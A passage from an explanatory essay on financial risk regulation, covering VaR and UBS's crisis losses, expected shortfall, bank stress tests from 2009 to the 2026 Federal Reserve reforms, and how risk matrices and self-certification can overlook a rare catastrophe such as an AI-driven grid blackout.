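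The admission about incentives amounts to a finding of displacement. UBS's record is consistent with that finding, but a bank that trusted the AAA ratings might have bought the same securities under a different rule.

### Causes other than VaR

Reliance on credit ratings is the strongest rival explanation for UBS's losses. The Commission found that the bank had treated AAA-rated CDOs as if they were as safe as AAA-rated government or corporate bonds, and that this mistake affected its VaR, stress tests and risk reports. Much of the error was therefore in the model's inputs, and switching to expected shortfall would not have corrected it.

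A limit on country risk pushed part of UBS's emergency cash reserve into asset-backed securities. According to the bank's shareholder report, quoted in Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, UBS's credit controllers downgraded Japan, which obliged the desk managing the reserve to cut its holdings of Japanese government bonds. The bank then set up a portfolio of asset-backed securities in late 2002 or early 2003. UBS later wrote down $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserves. This also looks like displacement, but VaR had little to do with it.

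Leverage, the use of borrowed money, made any mistake more expensive. UBS had no firm limits on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007, and it lent to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, whatever they did with the money. "Our balance sheet was too large," the bank admitted in a statement that Risk.net quoted in *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*. A cap on the balance sheet would have restrained the CDO desk even if every risk model had been wrong. But leverage is not entirely separate from VaR. UBS's managers tolerated the cheap internal funding partly because they trusted their risk controls to catch any problem.

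Other failures were due more to short-term borrowing. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, suffered a run in September 2007 after it could not raise enough money in the wholesale markets. Most of its assets were home loans that it did not trade, so a better trading VaR would not have saved it.

VaR did not cause lenders to make bad mortgages either, although it may have helped to finance them. According to the Commission, the CDO business could continue towards the end of the boom only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the super senior portions. Keeping them was cheaper while the capital charge was small. No one knows how much mortgage lending a higher charge would have stopped.

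Firms outside the bank capital rules suffered some of the largest losses. By February 2009 the insurer AIG had lost more than $60 billion on credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default, and specialist bond insurers had together lost a similar amount. Haldane compared their business to selling insurance against a stock market crash at prices based on the calm years. The insurers made much the same mistake as UBS, but without the incentive that the Basel trading rule gave UBS.

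### When the numbers helped

All the large investment banks used VaR, so it cannot explain why some lost so much more than others. According to the Commission, some of UBS's competitors began to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006.

Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a bank that cut its mortgage exposure early. Joe Nocera reported in *Risk Mismanagement*, a January 2009 article in the New York Times Magazine, that Goldman's mortgage business lost money on ten consecutive days in December 2006. The losses were small, but Viniar and others met to review the firm's positions, its VaR figures and its other models. The traders said they felt the market would get worse, and Goldman decided to reduce its exposure.

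VaR was one of several tools in that meeting, and the warning came from the daily profits and losses. The account comes largely from Goldman's own executives, who had a strong incentive to present the decision favourably. Still, it shows managers using risk figures as a reason to ask questions, whereas UBS's managers were reassured by theirs.

### The share of the blame

No one can put a defensible percentage on VaR's share of the blame. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission said no single factor explained UBS's losses and noted that the bank had not weighed the causes against one another. VaR's share also depends on which loss is in question.

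The VaR rule was probably a major reason why banks held so little capital against their trading losses, since it set a capital charge that the Basel Committee itself later judged inadequate. It also contributed to the losses by letting banks hold highly rated mortgage securities with little capital. It seems to have played a small part in the crisis as a whole compared with bad lending, high leverage and fragile funding. Even at UBS, mistaken faith in AAA ratings seems to have mattered more than the choice of VaR over another statistic.

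The rules required stress tests, so critics are also wrong when they say, as they sometimes do, that the rules ignored tail events. At UBS, stress tests were the main risk-management tool of the group's top executives. UBS based its scenarios on historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. In the terms used earlier, UBS discounted tail events rather than omitting them.

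## Did stress tests and the other reforms after 2008 fix the problem?

Before the crisis, banks chose most of their own stress scenarios, and no formula converted the results into capital requirements. Officials later changed both practices and rewrote the existing capital formula, first by including data from a crisis and then by replacing Value-at-Risk (VaR). Each change addressed a specific defect in the old rules.

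### A crisis in the data

Banks estimated VaR from recent prices, so the capital charge was lowest after a long calm. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a second charge, stressed VaR, as part of a package known as Basel 2.5. A bank takes the positions it holds today and recalculates their ten-day 99% VaR with prices from a twelve-month period of severe market stress. The Committee thought that a year from 2007–2008 would suit many portfolios. The charge became the sum of two parts:

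capital = max{VaR, (3 + p) × average VaR} + max{stressed VaR, (3 + p) × average stressed VaR}

The bank in the earlier example had a steady ten-day VaR of $31.6 million and a charge of $95 million. If crisis prices double its VaR, the second part of the charge is $190 million and the total is $285 million, three times the old charge. If the bank keeps the same positions, the second part also stays the same when markets calm down.

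Stressed VaR adds data from a past crisis to the model but keeps the 99% cut-off. Unless the crisis data raise portfolio B's chance of losing 1,000 from 0.5% to above 1%, its stressed VaR is still 10 and its total charge is 60. The method also needs data from a bad year, which a new kind of security doesn't have. The Basel Committee remained sceptical that banks' models could capture the risks of securitised products, which included UBS's collateralised debt obligations. It decided to set the capital for these products by a standard formula instead of internal models.

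### From Value-at-Risk to expected shortfall

The cut-off was the next target. In May 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, and in 2013 it settled on the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, again using data from a period of stress. The new level looks less strict than 99%, but for a normal distribution the two measures nearly coincide. With losses measured in standard deviations, the worst 2.5% begins at 1.96, and the average beyond that point is the height of the normal curve there divided by 2.5%:

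ES₉₇.₅ = φ(1.96) / 0.025 = 0.0584 / 0.025 ≈ 2.34

VaR₉₉ ≈ 2.33

A bank whose losses were normally distributed would therefore see almost no change. The difference is larger when the distribution has fat tails. For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall at 97.5% is about 11% higher than VaR at 99%. The difference is much larger for a portfolio with a small chance of an enormous loss. The table applies each rule to portfolios A and B, assuming that stress doesn't change their odds. The last row uses the minimum multiplier of 1.5 from the Committee's final 2019 standard.

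| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% VaR | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum charge, 1996 rule | 30 | 30 |
| Minimum charge with stressed VaR added | 60 | 60 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 8 | 206 |
| Minimum charge under expected shortfall | 12 | 309 |

For these two portfolios, the reform works as its designers intended. A's charge falls, B's rises tenfold from the 1996 figure, and a bank can no longer keep a crash loss out of its charge by leaving it beyond the cut-off. This assumes that the model includes the loss of 1,000.

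Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR. Jón Daníelsson, who had criticised VaR before the crisis, also had reservations about its replacement. In *Why risk is so hard to measure* (2017), he and Zhou simulated fat-tailed returns and estimated both measures at the 99% level from 300 days of data. After excluding the most extreme 1% of results, VaR estimates ranged from 0.61 to 2.46 times the true value, and expected shortfall estimates from 0.42 to 3.42 times. In their theory, the 97.5% expected shortfall is the less precise of the two regulatory measures whenever the tail index, which is lower for fatter tails, is below six. The average for US shares was 3.31. The difference in precision was smaller with actual share prices, and with only 300 days of data expected shortfall did slightly better on one measure of precision.

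Danielsson and Zhou concluded that in practice a bank might as well multiply its VaR by a constant rather than calculate expected shortfall. On their approximation, a typical US share would have an expected shortfall about 9% above its 99% VaR. Their conclusion is reasonable for a portfolio of ordinary shares, whose tails follow a regular pattern, but no constant works for both A and B. Danielsson and Zhou did accept one reason to prefer expected shortfall, which is that banks find it harder to manipulate.

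Expected shortfall is also hard to backtest, because it is an average and a supervisor cannot check an average by counting exceptions. The Committee therefore kept backtesting VaR while setting capital by expected shortfall, so a loss of 1,000 still counts as a single exception. Danielsson and Zhou also showed that a bank can exploit the randomness in this test. In a typical case, it could report a VaR about 5% too low and still have the usual 89% chance of a green result. A bank can under-report by more when its portfolio has fatter tails, which gives a bank with too little capital a reason to add tail risk.

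The Committee also corrected the ten-day assumption. During the crisis, many assets had taken longer than ten days to sell, and banks took further losses while they waited. The new framework therefore sorts risks by how long a bank would need to exit them in a stressed market. In the final standard, these periods range from 10 to 120 days. Under square-root scaling, a 120-day period multiplies the ten-day figure by about 3.5.

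### The test of 19 American banks

Even a better formula draws on past prices, whereas a stress test starts from a scenario that need not have happened. In February 2009 the US Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced that supervisors would test the 19 American banking groups with more than $100 billion in assets at the same time and against the same scenarios. Investors did not know which of these banks were insolvent, and the banks' own statements no longer reassured them.

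The supervisors set a baseline and a "more adverse" scenario for 2009 and 2010. The adverse scenario had unemployment averaging 10.3% in 2010 and house prices falling by 22% in 2009 alone. Each bank estimated its losses and earnings, and teams of examiners compared these estimates across banks and replaced any that looked too optimistic. A bank had to finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital of 6% of its risk-weighted assets, including 4% in common equity, the kind that absorbs losses first.

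According to the results published in May, the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over the two years. Loan losses would reach 9.1%, a higher rate than in the 1930s. Ten banks had six months to raise a combined $75 billion of additional capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America. Nine managed without new government money, and the Treasury put more into the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC.

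The 2009 stress test has a good reputation, and officials and researchers have credited it with reducing uncertainty about the banks. The severity of its adverse scenario cannot fully explain this, because unemployment in 2009 turned out higher than the scenario assumed, though it was lower in 2010. Supervisors published results for each bank, so investors could check them against their own estimates. They also named the banks that fell short. This did not have to start a run, because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, a 2015 study by the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen, called that promise critical to the test's credibility. The Federal Reserve was also buying assets on a huge scale that spring, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery in confidence the test produced.

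### Annual tests and reverse tests

The Federal Reserve made the exercise permanent in 2010, and the Dodd-Frank Act soon required stress tests of every banking group with more than $50 billion in assets. Since 2020 the result has fed directly into capital requirements through the stress capital buffer, which sits on top of the minimum:

buffer = max{2.5%, fall in capital ratio under stress + four quarters of planned dividends}

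The capital ratio is common equity divided by risk-weighted assets, and dividends are measured as a share of the same assets. Unlike the 1996 rule, the formula has a fixed link between a stress scenario and a capital requirement. If the test shows that a bank's capital ratio would fall by four percentage points in a severe recession, the bank has to hold at least four points more than the minimum.

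In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) published stress test results for 32 banks. In the test's scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, share prices fell by 58% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. The banks together lost nearly $708 billion, yet their capital ratio fell only from 12.8% to 11.2%. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, noted that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform. For a bank whose ratio fell by the same 1.6 percentage points, the test would not raise the required capital buffer above its 2.5% floor unless the bank's dividends exceeded 0.9% of its risk-weighted assets.

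Reverse stress tests can reveal weaknesses that a supervisor has not imagined and that a scenario common to all banks would therefore miss. The bank starts from its own failure and works back to the events that could cause it. The Basel Committee recommended the exercise in 2009, and Britain's Financial Services Authority made it compulsory for banks from December 2010. Because the exercise assumes failure, the bank cannot dismiss a scenario as too unlikely to consider. But the test has no pass mark or capital formula. The bank devises the scenario itself, and the test's effect depends on whether directors and supervisors act on it, as with the tests that Andrew Haldane called camouflage.

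### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pass for six years

The United States had tied capital to a regulator's stress test once before. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law created a supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to check every quarter whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of severe losses, plus 30% more to cover management failures.

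OFHEO took almost a decade to build its stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When the test came into use in 2002, economists including Joseph Stiglitz concluded that companies meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported enough capital to pass in all 24 quarters to June 2008. That September, the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

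Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, and compared its forecasts with what borrowers did. OFHEO had estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Even using actual house prices and interest rates, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The real figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

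Lending had changed in ways the model did not capture. In the older data, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008 it was sixteen times as likely. The model also had no variable for the borrower's credit score or for missing proof of income, and the two companies were buying more loans without full documents. The test required no more capital for such a loan than for a documented loan that was otherwise the same. This seems to have made displacement possible, although the study does not show that either company chose loans for this reason.

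Re-estimating the model every quarter cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. If the test had included credit scores, documentation and local unemployment, it would have revealed a capital shortage a year before the rescue.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO had to base it on the worst regional experience on record, and chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. In the resulting scenario, house prices rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are moving into their riskiest years, and then fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in the actual bust. If OFHEO had combined the improved model with the actual fall in prices, it would have found the shortage at the end of 2006.

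The three economists did not consider the scenario's mildness a fault in itself, because a test severe enough to cover every possible crisis might cost more than it was worth. That is a fair defence of the depth of the fall, but a weaker defence of giving borrowers two and a half good years first.

OFHEO also tested only the mortgages already on the books. The loans that contributed most to the companies' failure dated from 2007 and 2008, so a test at the end of 2006 could not have included them. A warning then might still have prevented some of the purchases. Officials had debated including future business in the 1990s but decided that the benefits would not justify the effort of guessing its size and quality.

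The stress test never required more capital than a simpler rule did. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% from 2003 to 2007, while the statutory minimum, a fixedercentage of assets and guarantees, required between 3% and 4.5%. Neither was enough, and because the test didn't increase the capital required, its main effect for six years was to reassure people.

### European banks that passed

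In July 2010 European supervisors published the results of a stress test of 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The two largest Irish banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, largely because of its banks, and the state took majority control of Allied Irish in December.

The new European Banking Authority ran a tougher version in July 2011. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, had a core capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, more than twice the pass mark. It collapsed that October. Belgium bought its domestic bank for €4 billion, and three governments offered guarantees of up to €90 billion for its borrowing. The group behind the Spanish lender Bankia passed with 5.4% and asked for €19 billion in May 2012.

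The main omission from both tests was a default by a eurozone government, although investors were worried that Greece and others would not repay. In 2010 supervisors marked down government bonds only in banks' trading books, and banks held most of their government bonds elsewhere. European governments were then insisting that no default would happen, and a supervisor who tested for one would have contradicted them. When the Authority revalued government bonds and raised the required capital ratio to 9% in late 2011, it found a shortfall of about €115 billion.

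Dexia, by contrast, ran out of funding before it ran out of measured capital. It had financed long-term bonds with short-term loans, but the test only compared losses with capital. The 2011 exercise was still useful in one way, because the Authority published thousands of figures on each bank, including its holdings of each government's debt, and analysts could apply their own loss estimates to them.

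Europe had no equivalent of the US Treasury's promise. Each government would have had to rescue its own banks, and several could hardly afford to. An authority in that position has a reason to avoid finding a large capital shortfall, however technically skilled it is.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion in assets, as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Almost none of these would default, but they lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB planned to keep until maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, a loss almost as large as its equity of about $16 billion. On 9 March 2023, a day after SVB announced a loss on selling other bonds, depositors withdrew over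 $40 billion. They had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that SVB had never faced the supervisory stress test. Congress had raised the size threshold in 2018, and the Federal Reserve had loosened its rules for banks of SVB's size the following year. The new rules also phased in slowly for growing banks, so SVB's first test would have come in 2024.

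An earlier stress test would probably have missed the danger. The severe scenarios of those years described a deep recession in which interest rates fell or stayed near zero. In the version published in February 2023, a month before SVB failed, short-term rates dropped from over 4% to almost zero. Falling rates raise the value of bonds, so SVB's largest risk would have looked like a strength. Even in a scenario with rising rates, the capital figures would have left out most of the losses, because banks do not deduct losses on bonds they intend to keep.

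The review found that SVB had failed its internal liquidity stress tests and had exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers responded to one breach by assuming that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing the balance sheet. The bank also removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose, because managers were more worried about earnings if rates fell.

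The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios still assume that interest rates fall. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 3.3 percentage points in the 2025 scenario and by 1.8 in the 2026 version. Banks' projected capital was lower in 2026 partly because the smaller fall in rates gave them smaller gains on their bonds. Rates usually do fall in a recession, but a test with one main scenario can include only one direction for rates. In October 2025, Barr said that the rules on interest-rate risk still needed work (Xiao, 2025, *Interest rate risk rules need more work, says Fed's Barr*).

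### The argument over publishing the test

American banks, by contrast, complained that they could not predict the annual test. The Federal Reserve wrote a new scenario each year and ran the banks' data through models that it only partly described. A bank's required capital could jump even if its business had changed little. The Federal Reserve (2019) agreed to release much more information about the models but wanted to keep its ability to test banks independently.

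In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comment on major changes to its stress tests, citing developments in administrative law (*Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Industry groups sued the same month, demanding more say in how the tests were designed. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging results over two years, and in October it opened its models and the 2026 scenarios to public comment. It then froze every bank's buffer requirement until 2027, so the 2026 test did not affect how much capital banks had to hold.

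The board adopted both sets of changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will comment each year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Averaging begins in 2028, once there are two years of results from models open to comment. The Federal Reserve expects requirements to swing about half as much from year to year, with little change in their overall level.

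Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Let X be a bank's result in each year. Without averaging, the requirement changes by this year's X minus last year's. With averaging, last year's result appears in both averages and cancels:

(X₂₀₂₈ + X₂₀₂₇)/2 − (X₂₀₂₇ + X₂₀₂₆)/2 = (X₂₀₂₈ − X₂₀₂₆)/2

If results vary independently around a steady level, the typical change is exactly half as large. The response to a newly discovered weakness is also halved in the first year. If a new scenario shows that a bank needs a buffer of 5% where 3% was enough before, its buffer rises only to 4%.

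Supporters of publication argued mainly on grounds of fairness. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, said that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", as quoted in regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025). A supporting statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) the same day added that outside comments would improve the models and scenarios. This is plausible, because OFHEO's model had errors that anyone with recent loan data could have found.

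Opponents of publishing the full stress-test models expect banks to move into assets whose losses the models understate, which would lower their capital requirements without reducing their risk. If every large bank finds the same gap, they all become exposed to the same shock. The Federal Reserve had given both reasons for withholding the full models when it prepared its 2019 changes. Danielsson and Zhou made a similar point about trading capital. They argued that risk-takers have more trouble working around a control they know less about, and that regulators cannot keep a published capital model secret.

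For example, banks had two months to rearrange their positions for the 2026 stress test. The Federal Reserve (2025) released draft scenarios on 24 October 2025 and measured banks' capital as of the end of December, and the final scenarios were much the same as the drafts. Banks had little reason to rearrange their positions that year because their buffers were frozen. The final rules change the test calendar and add a second market shock for banks with large trading books, which will make the test harder for them to prepare for. These banks must count whichever shock causes the larger loss.

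The experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that, besides the risk of gaming, full disclosure can gradually leave a stress test out of date. The law required their regulator, OFHEO, to disclose its whole test, and it published every equation and parameter in the Federal Register. OFHEO never updated them, and Frame and colleagues suggest this may be because any important change would have been administratively cumbersome. The Federal Reserve has now promised to consult before making major changes to its own models. Annual consultation is less burdensome than the process OFHEO faced, but a supervisor who spots a new risk will need longer to add it to the test.

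Barr cast the only vote against the final rules and warned that they would weaken both the test and the banks. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had a more basic objection. According to 鲍, Appel thought the stress tests were becoming increasingly hollow and that the Federal Reserve should stop using them to set capital requirements. He wanted the Fed to use them flexibly instead, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

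### Market-risk rules that have yet to arrive

Expected shortfall has been slow to become law. In March 2026 American regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal for adopting the final Basel standards and issued three new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new version had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). In June, banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026). The Committee first proposed dropping VaR and stressed VaR in 2012, but American banks' trading capital will continue to be based on them until a final rule takes effect.

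The new proposals are also milder. ISDA, the trade body for derivatives dealers, calculated that regulators had cut the capital impact of the internal-models rules by 59% (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). The American regulators also rejected the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total capital requirement below the standard formula's result. The floor was meant to protect against undetected errors in those models.

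The EU twice postponed its version of the market-risk rules, from January 2025 to January 2027, so that its banks would not face them before American competitors did. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority chose January 2027 for most of its package and January 2028 for the part covering banks' own trading models. Wilkes (2026) wrote in *Europe’s next chore* that the American rejection of the floor left the EU with difficult decisions. Jurisdictions may wait for one another even if each would prefer the stricter rule, and memory of the crisis fades in the meantime.

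### What separated useful tests from empty ones

The severity of the scenarios does not explain very well which of these tests worked. The American test of 2009 was the one that succeeded, though its scenario was only moderately harsh compared with what followed. It used current data on current loans, and examiners could overrule the banks. OFHEO, an independent supervisor, spent years carefully developing its test, whose worst flaw was that it was out of date.

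The money behind the test mattered more. In 2009, US supervisors could announce that ten large banks were short of capital because the Treasury was ready to provide it. European supervisors had no such support, and the shortfalls they reported were small. For a test to work, someone must also lose from a bad result. Silicon Valley Bank's internal tests found its problem, but its managers were free to change an assumption instead of the portfolio.

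The most persistent weakness is that the tests leave out important risks. The relevant tests did not measure Dexia's short-term funding, SVB's bond losses or the loans that Fannie Mae had yet to buy, so a harsher recession in the same tests would have revealed little about them. Reverse stress tests and varied scenarios are the natural remedy, but they conflict with using a test to set capital, because banks reasonably want a binding requirement to be predictable, and a predictable test is poor at finding unexpected risks.

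Regulators can explore risks separately from setting capital requirements. In 2024, after SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve ran an exploratory exercise alongside its main test, with scenarios in which deposits became much more expensive for banks while interest rates rose. It published results only for the banks as a group, and the exercise did not change any bank's capital requirement.

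## By what steps can a compliance process lose a catastrophic scenario?

Bank supervisors write severe scenarios and give them to every large bank. Companies in most other industries must devise their own, and each scenario must then pass through several stages of paperwork before it changes anything. For example, a company might sell electricity utilities an AI system that forecasts demand and advises control-room staff on how to route power. During a heatwave, faulty weather data could lead the system to give the same bad advice to six neighbouring utilities at once. Overloaded lines would switch off automatically, the failure would spread, and tens of millions of people would lose power for weeks. In this example, the blackout has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any given year and would cost $1 trillion.

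The company defines the scope of its risk assessment, lists the hazards, scores them and tests the product. It then decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards (the residual risk), and it reviews the assessment when something goes wrong. This process can lose the blackout scenario even if nobody is careless. If each of the six stages independently kept nine in ten such scenarios, only 53% would remain after all six.

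### Scope and hazard lists

Risk assessments often start from a product's intended use, which here is to advise a utility while a person in the control room makes every decision. An assessor who starts there will think of wrong forecasts, confusing screens and staff who trust the system too much. These problems all concern a single customer, but the blackout requires six customers to make the same mistake at once. The utilities are also unlikely to notice the danger, because each assesses only its own control room. Some rules, such as the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, also cover foreseeable misuse, but the utilities in this scenario are using the system as the company intended.

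The risks the company can foresee depend on where it looks. Regional blackouts are missing from a list of familiar AI harms, such as bias, privacy breaches and inaccurate output, but they do appear in the history of the electricity grid. In August 2003 a software bug silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility, and a local problem grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A grid engineer would probably put the scenario on the list, but a compliance officer working from a template probably would not.

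*Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski's 2023 study of American and European laws and proposals, found that they left much of this work to companies. One American bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, covered "any material negative impact" and relied on companies to identify those impacts. A duty that broad includes the blackout, but a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken it by failing to think of one.

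Kaminski argues that risk regulation works best on quantifiable harms and handles known gaps in knowledge better than complete surprises. Most of the neglected harms Kaminski discusses are common, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and injuries to dignity. On this account, compliance processes filter out harms that are hard to measure, including catastrophes. Kaminski accepts that risk regulation is "arguably well suited" to taking precautions against catastrophes, provided that someone has foreseen them.

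### Scoring the blackout

Suppose the blackout makes the list. Many companies rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood score with a severity score. This company uses a five-by-five matrix with the following scales.

| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 1,000 years | Up to $100,000 |
| 2 | Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Up to $1 million |
| 3 | Once in 10 to 100 years | Up to $10 million |
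| 4 | Once in 1 to 10 years | Up to $100 million |
| 5 | More than once a year | More than $100 million |

The blackout competes for attention with a routine problem. About once a year, a poor forecast forces utilities to buy expensive power at short notice, at a cost of $10 million. The company multiplies the two scores for each hazard:

blackout: 1 × 5 = 5

poor forecast: 4 × 3 = 12

The expected losses are in the opposite order:

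blackout: 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year

poor forecast: 1 × $10 million = $10 million a year

If the company investigates hazards that score ten or more, it will work on its forecasts but not investigate the blackout. No event in the lowest likelihood category can score more than five, so the company would not investigate the blackout even if it cost $100 trillion.

Part of the trouble is that the top severity category has no upper limit, so a loss of $1 trillion gets the same score as a loss of $101 million. The company also multiplies the scores, but because each point stands for a tenfold step, it should add them, as with logarithms. If it extended both scales in tenfold steps as far as necessary and added the scores, the blackout would get 0 for likelihood and 8 for severity, a total of 8, against 4 + 3 = 7 for the poor forecast. The blackout would then correctly rank higher,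 and the one-point gap would represent the tenfold difference in expected loss. Adding the scores without extending the scales gives 6 for the blackout and 7 for the poor forecast, which still ranks the forecast higher.

### What Cox proved

Better scales would help this company, but some of the problem is common to all such grids. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Cox (2008) analysed them mathematically and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Because the scores depend on judgement, two people can reach opposite ratings for the same pair.

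Matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are frequent. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's simplest example, a two-by-two matrix. Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with the line between "low" and "high" at 0.5, and suppose that every hazard satisfies

frequency = 0.75 − severity

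A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it a low risk, although the product of the two numbers is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 gets a medium rating because its frequency is high, but its product is only 0.035. Both hazards lie on the line where frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and every low-rated hazard on that line has a larger product than every medium-rated one. Choosing between the two groups at random would therefore identify the larger risk more often than following the matrix. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Vatanpour and colleagues think the pattern is common, because risk management has already made many severe hazards rare.

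Recolouring the cells of a risk matrix cannot fully fix it. Hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so some cells must mix larger risks with smaller ones. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, lists Cox's three requirements for a sensible matrix. Every hazard in the top category should be larger than every hazard in the bottom one. A small increase in likelihood and severity should never move a hazard from the bottom category to the top. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories.

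Cox proved that a matrix can meet these conditions only if all the cells for the lowest likelihood and all the cells for the lowest severity are green, the colour of the lowest priority. Even the most severe harm is green if it falls in the lowest likelihood category, because that category extends down to zero. The blackout shares its cell with a trillion-dollar event that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening each year, and so an expected loss of one dollar a year. To separate the two, the company has to estimate their probabilities, which the matrix was supposed to make unnecessary.

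Cox advised people to use matrices with caution, and the errors may matter less in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues tried a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix nevertheless separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, although the largest "low" risk was about a thousand times the smallest. The error that Cox predicted appeared only after the researchers added invented hazards. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

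Their test included no high or very high risks, probably because blood services had already reduced them. HIV came out as a low risk because so few donations carried it. That low rating is a good reason to keep screening donors, but a blood service could also cite it, very wrongly, as a reason to stop.

### Testing and acceptance

Suppose an alert manager overrules the matrix and asks for tests. The company can easily measure the system's average error on last year's demand. Testing six utilities, their software and their staff together on a day of bad weather data is much harder. If the network has 100 components and serious failures arise when six of them interact, there are about 1.2 billion sets of six to check, which would take 38 years at one set per second. The testers will therefore check a sample of sets, or test the components one at a time, and a manager who reads that the system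 passed every test may assume that the tests covered the blackout.

Many of the schemes that Kaminski examined then left the company itself to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. None of them set up a true licensing system. Kaminski called the draft EU AI Act's assessment before sale "licensing 'ultra-lite'", although the draft required outside inspection of some safety-related systems.

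Self-certification would be a problem here even if the company calculated everything correctly. If the company is worth $500 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss from the blackout is only $50,000 a year. Other people bear almost all of the $100 million expected annual loss. A backup system that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a blackout would save society an expected $50 million a year, but it would save the company only $25,000. If customers can claim for poor forecasts, those cost the company $10 million a year, so the matrix was right, from the company's point of view, to rank them above the blackout.

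Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, includes "underdeterrence" among the reasons why societies neglect rare catastrophes. The title adapts the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, overuse it. Societies can learn from such failures and organise to prevent them, but rare catastrophes give them no experience to learn from. Wiener also gives psychological reasons. People judge dangers partly by the examples they can recall, and they have no examples of these catastrophes. They also become numb to very large numbers of victims. Haldane's "disaster myopia" among bankers was a related problem, although the bankers had experienced earlier disasters.

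Wiener argues that rare catastrophes worry the public less than they worry experts, although the reverse is often true of familiar dangers. A regulator who lets the company ignore the blackout will therefore hear few complaints from voters. Kaminski wants AI rules to rely more on civil liability, partly because court cases show regulators where their standards are failing. But the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter this company, which would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a trillion-dollar blackout.

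### Learning from incidents

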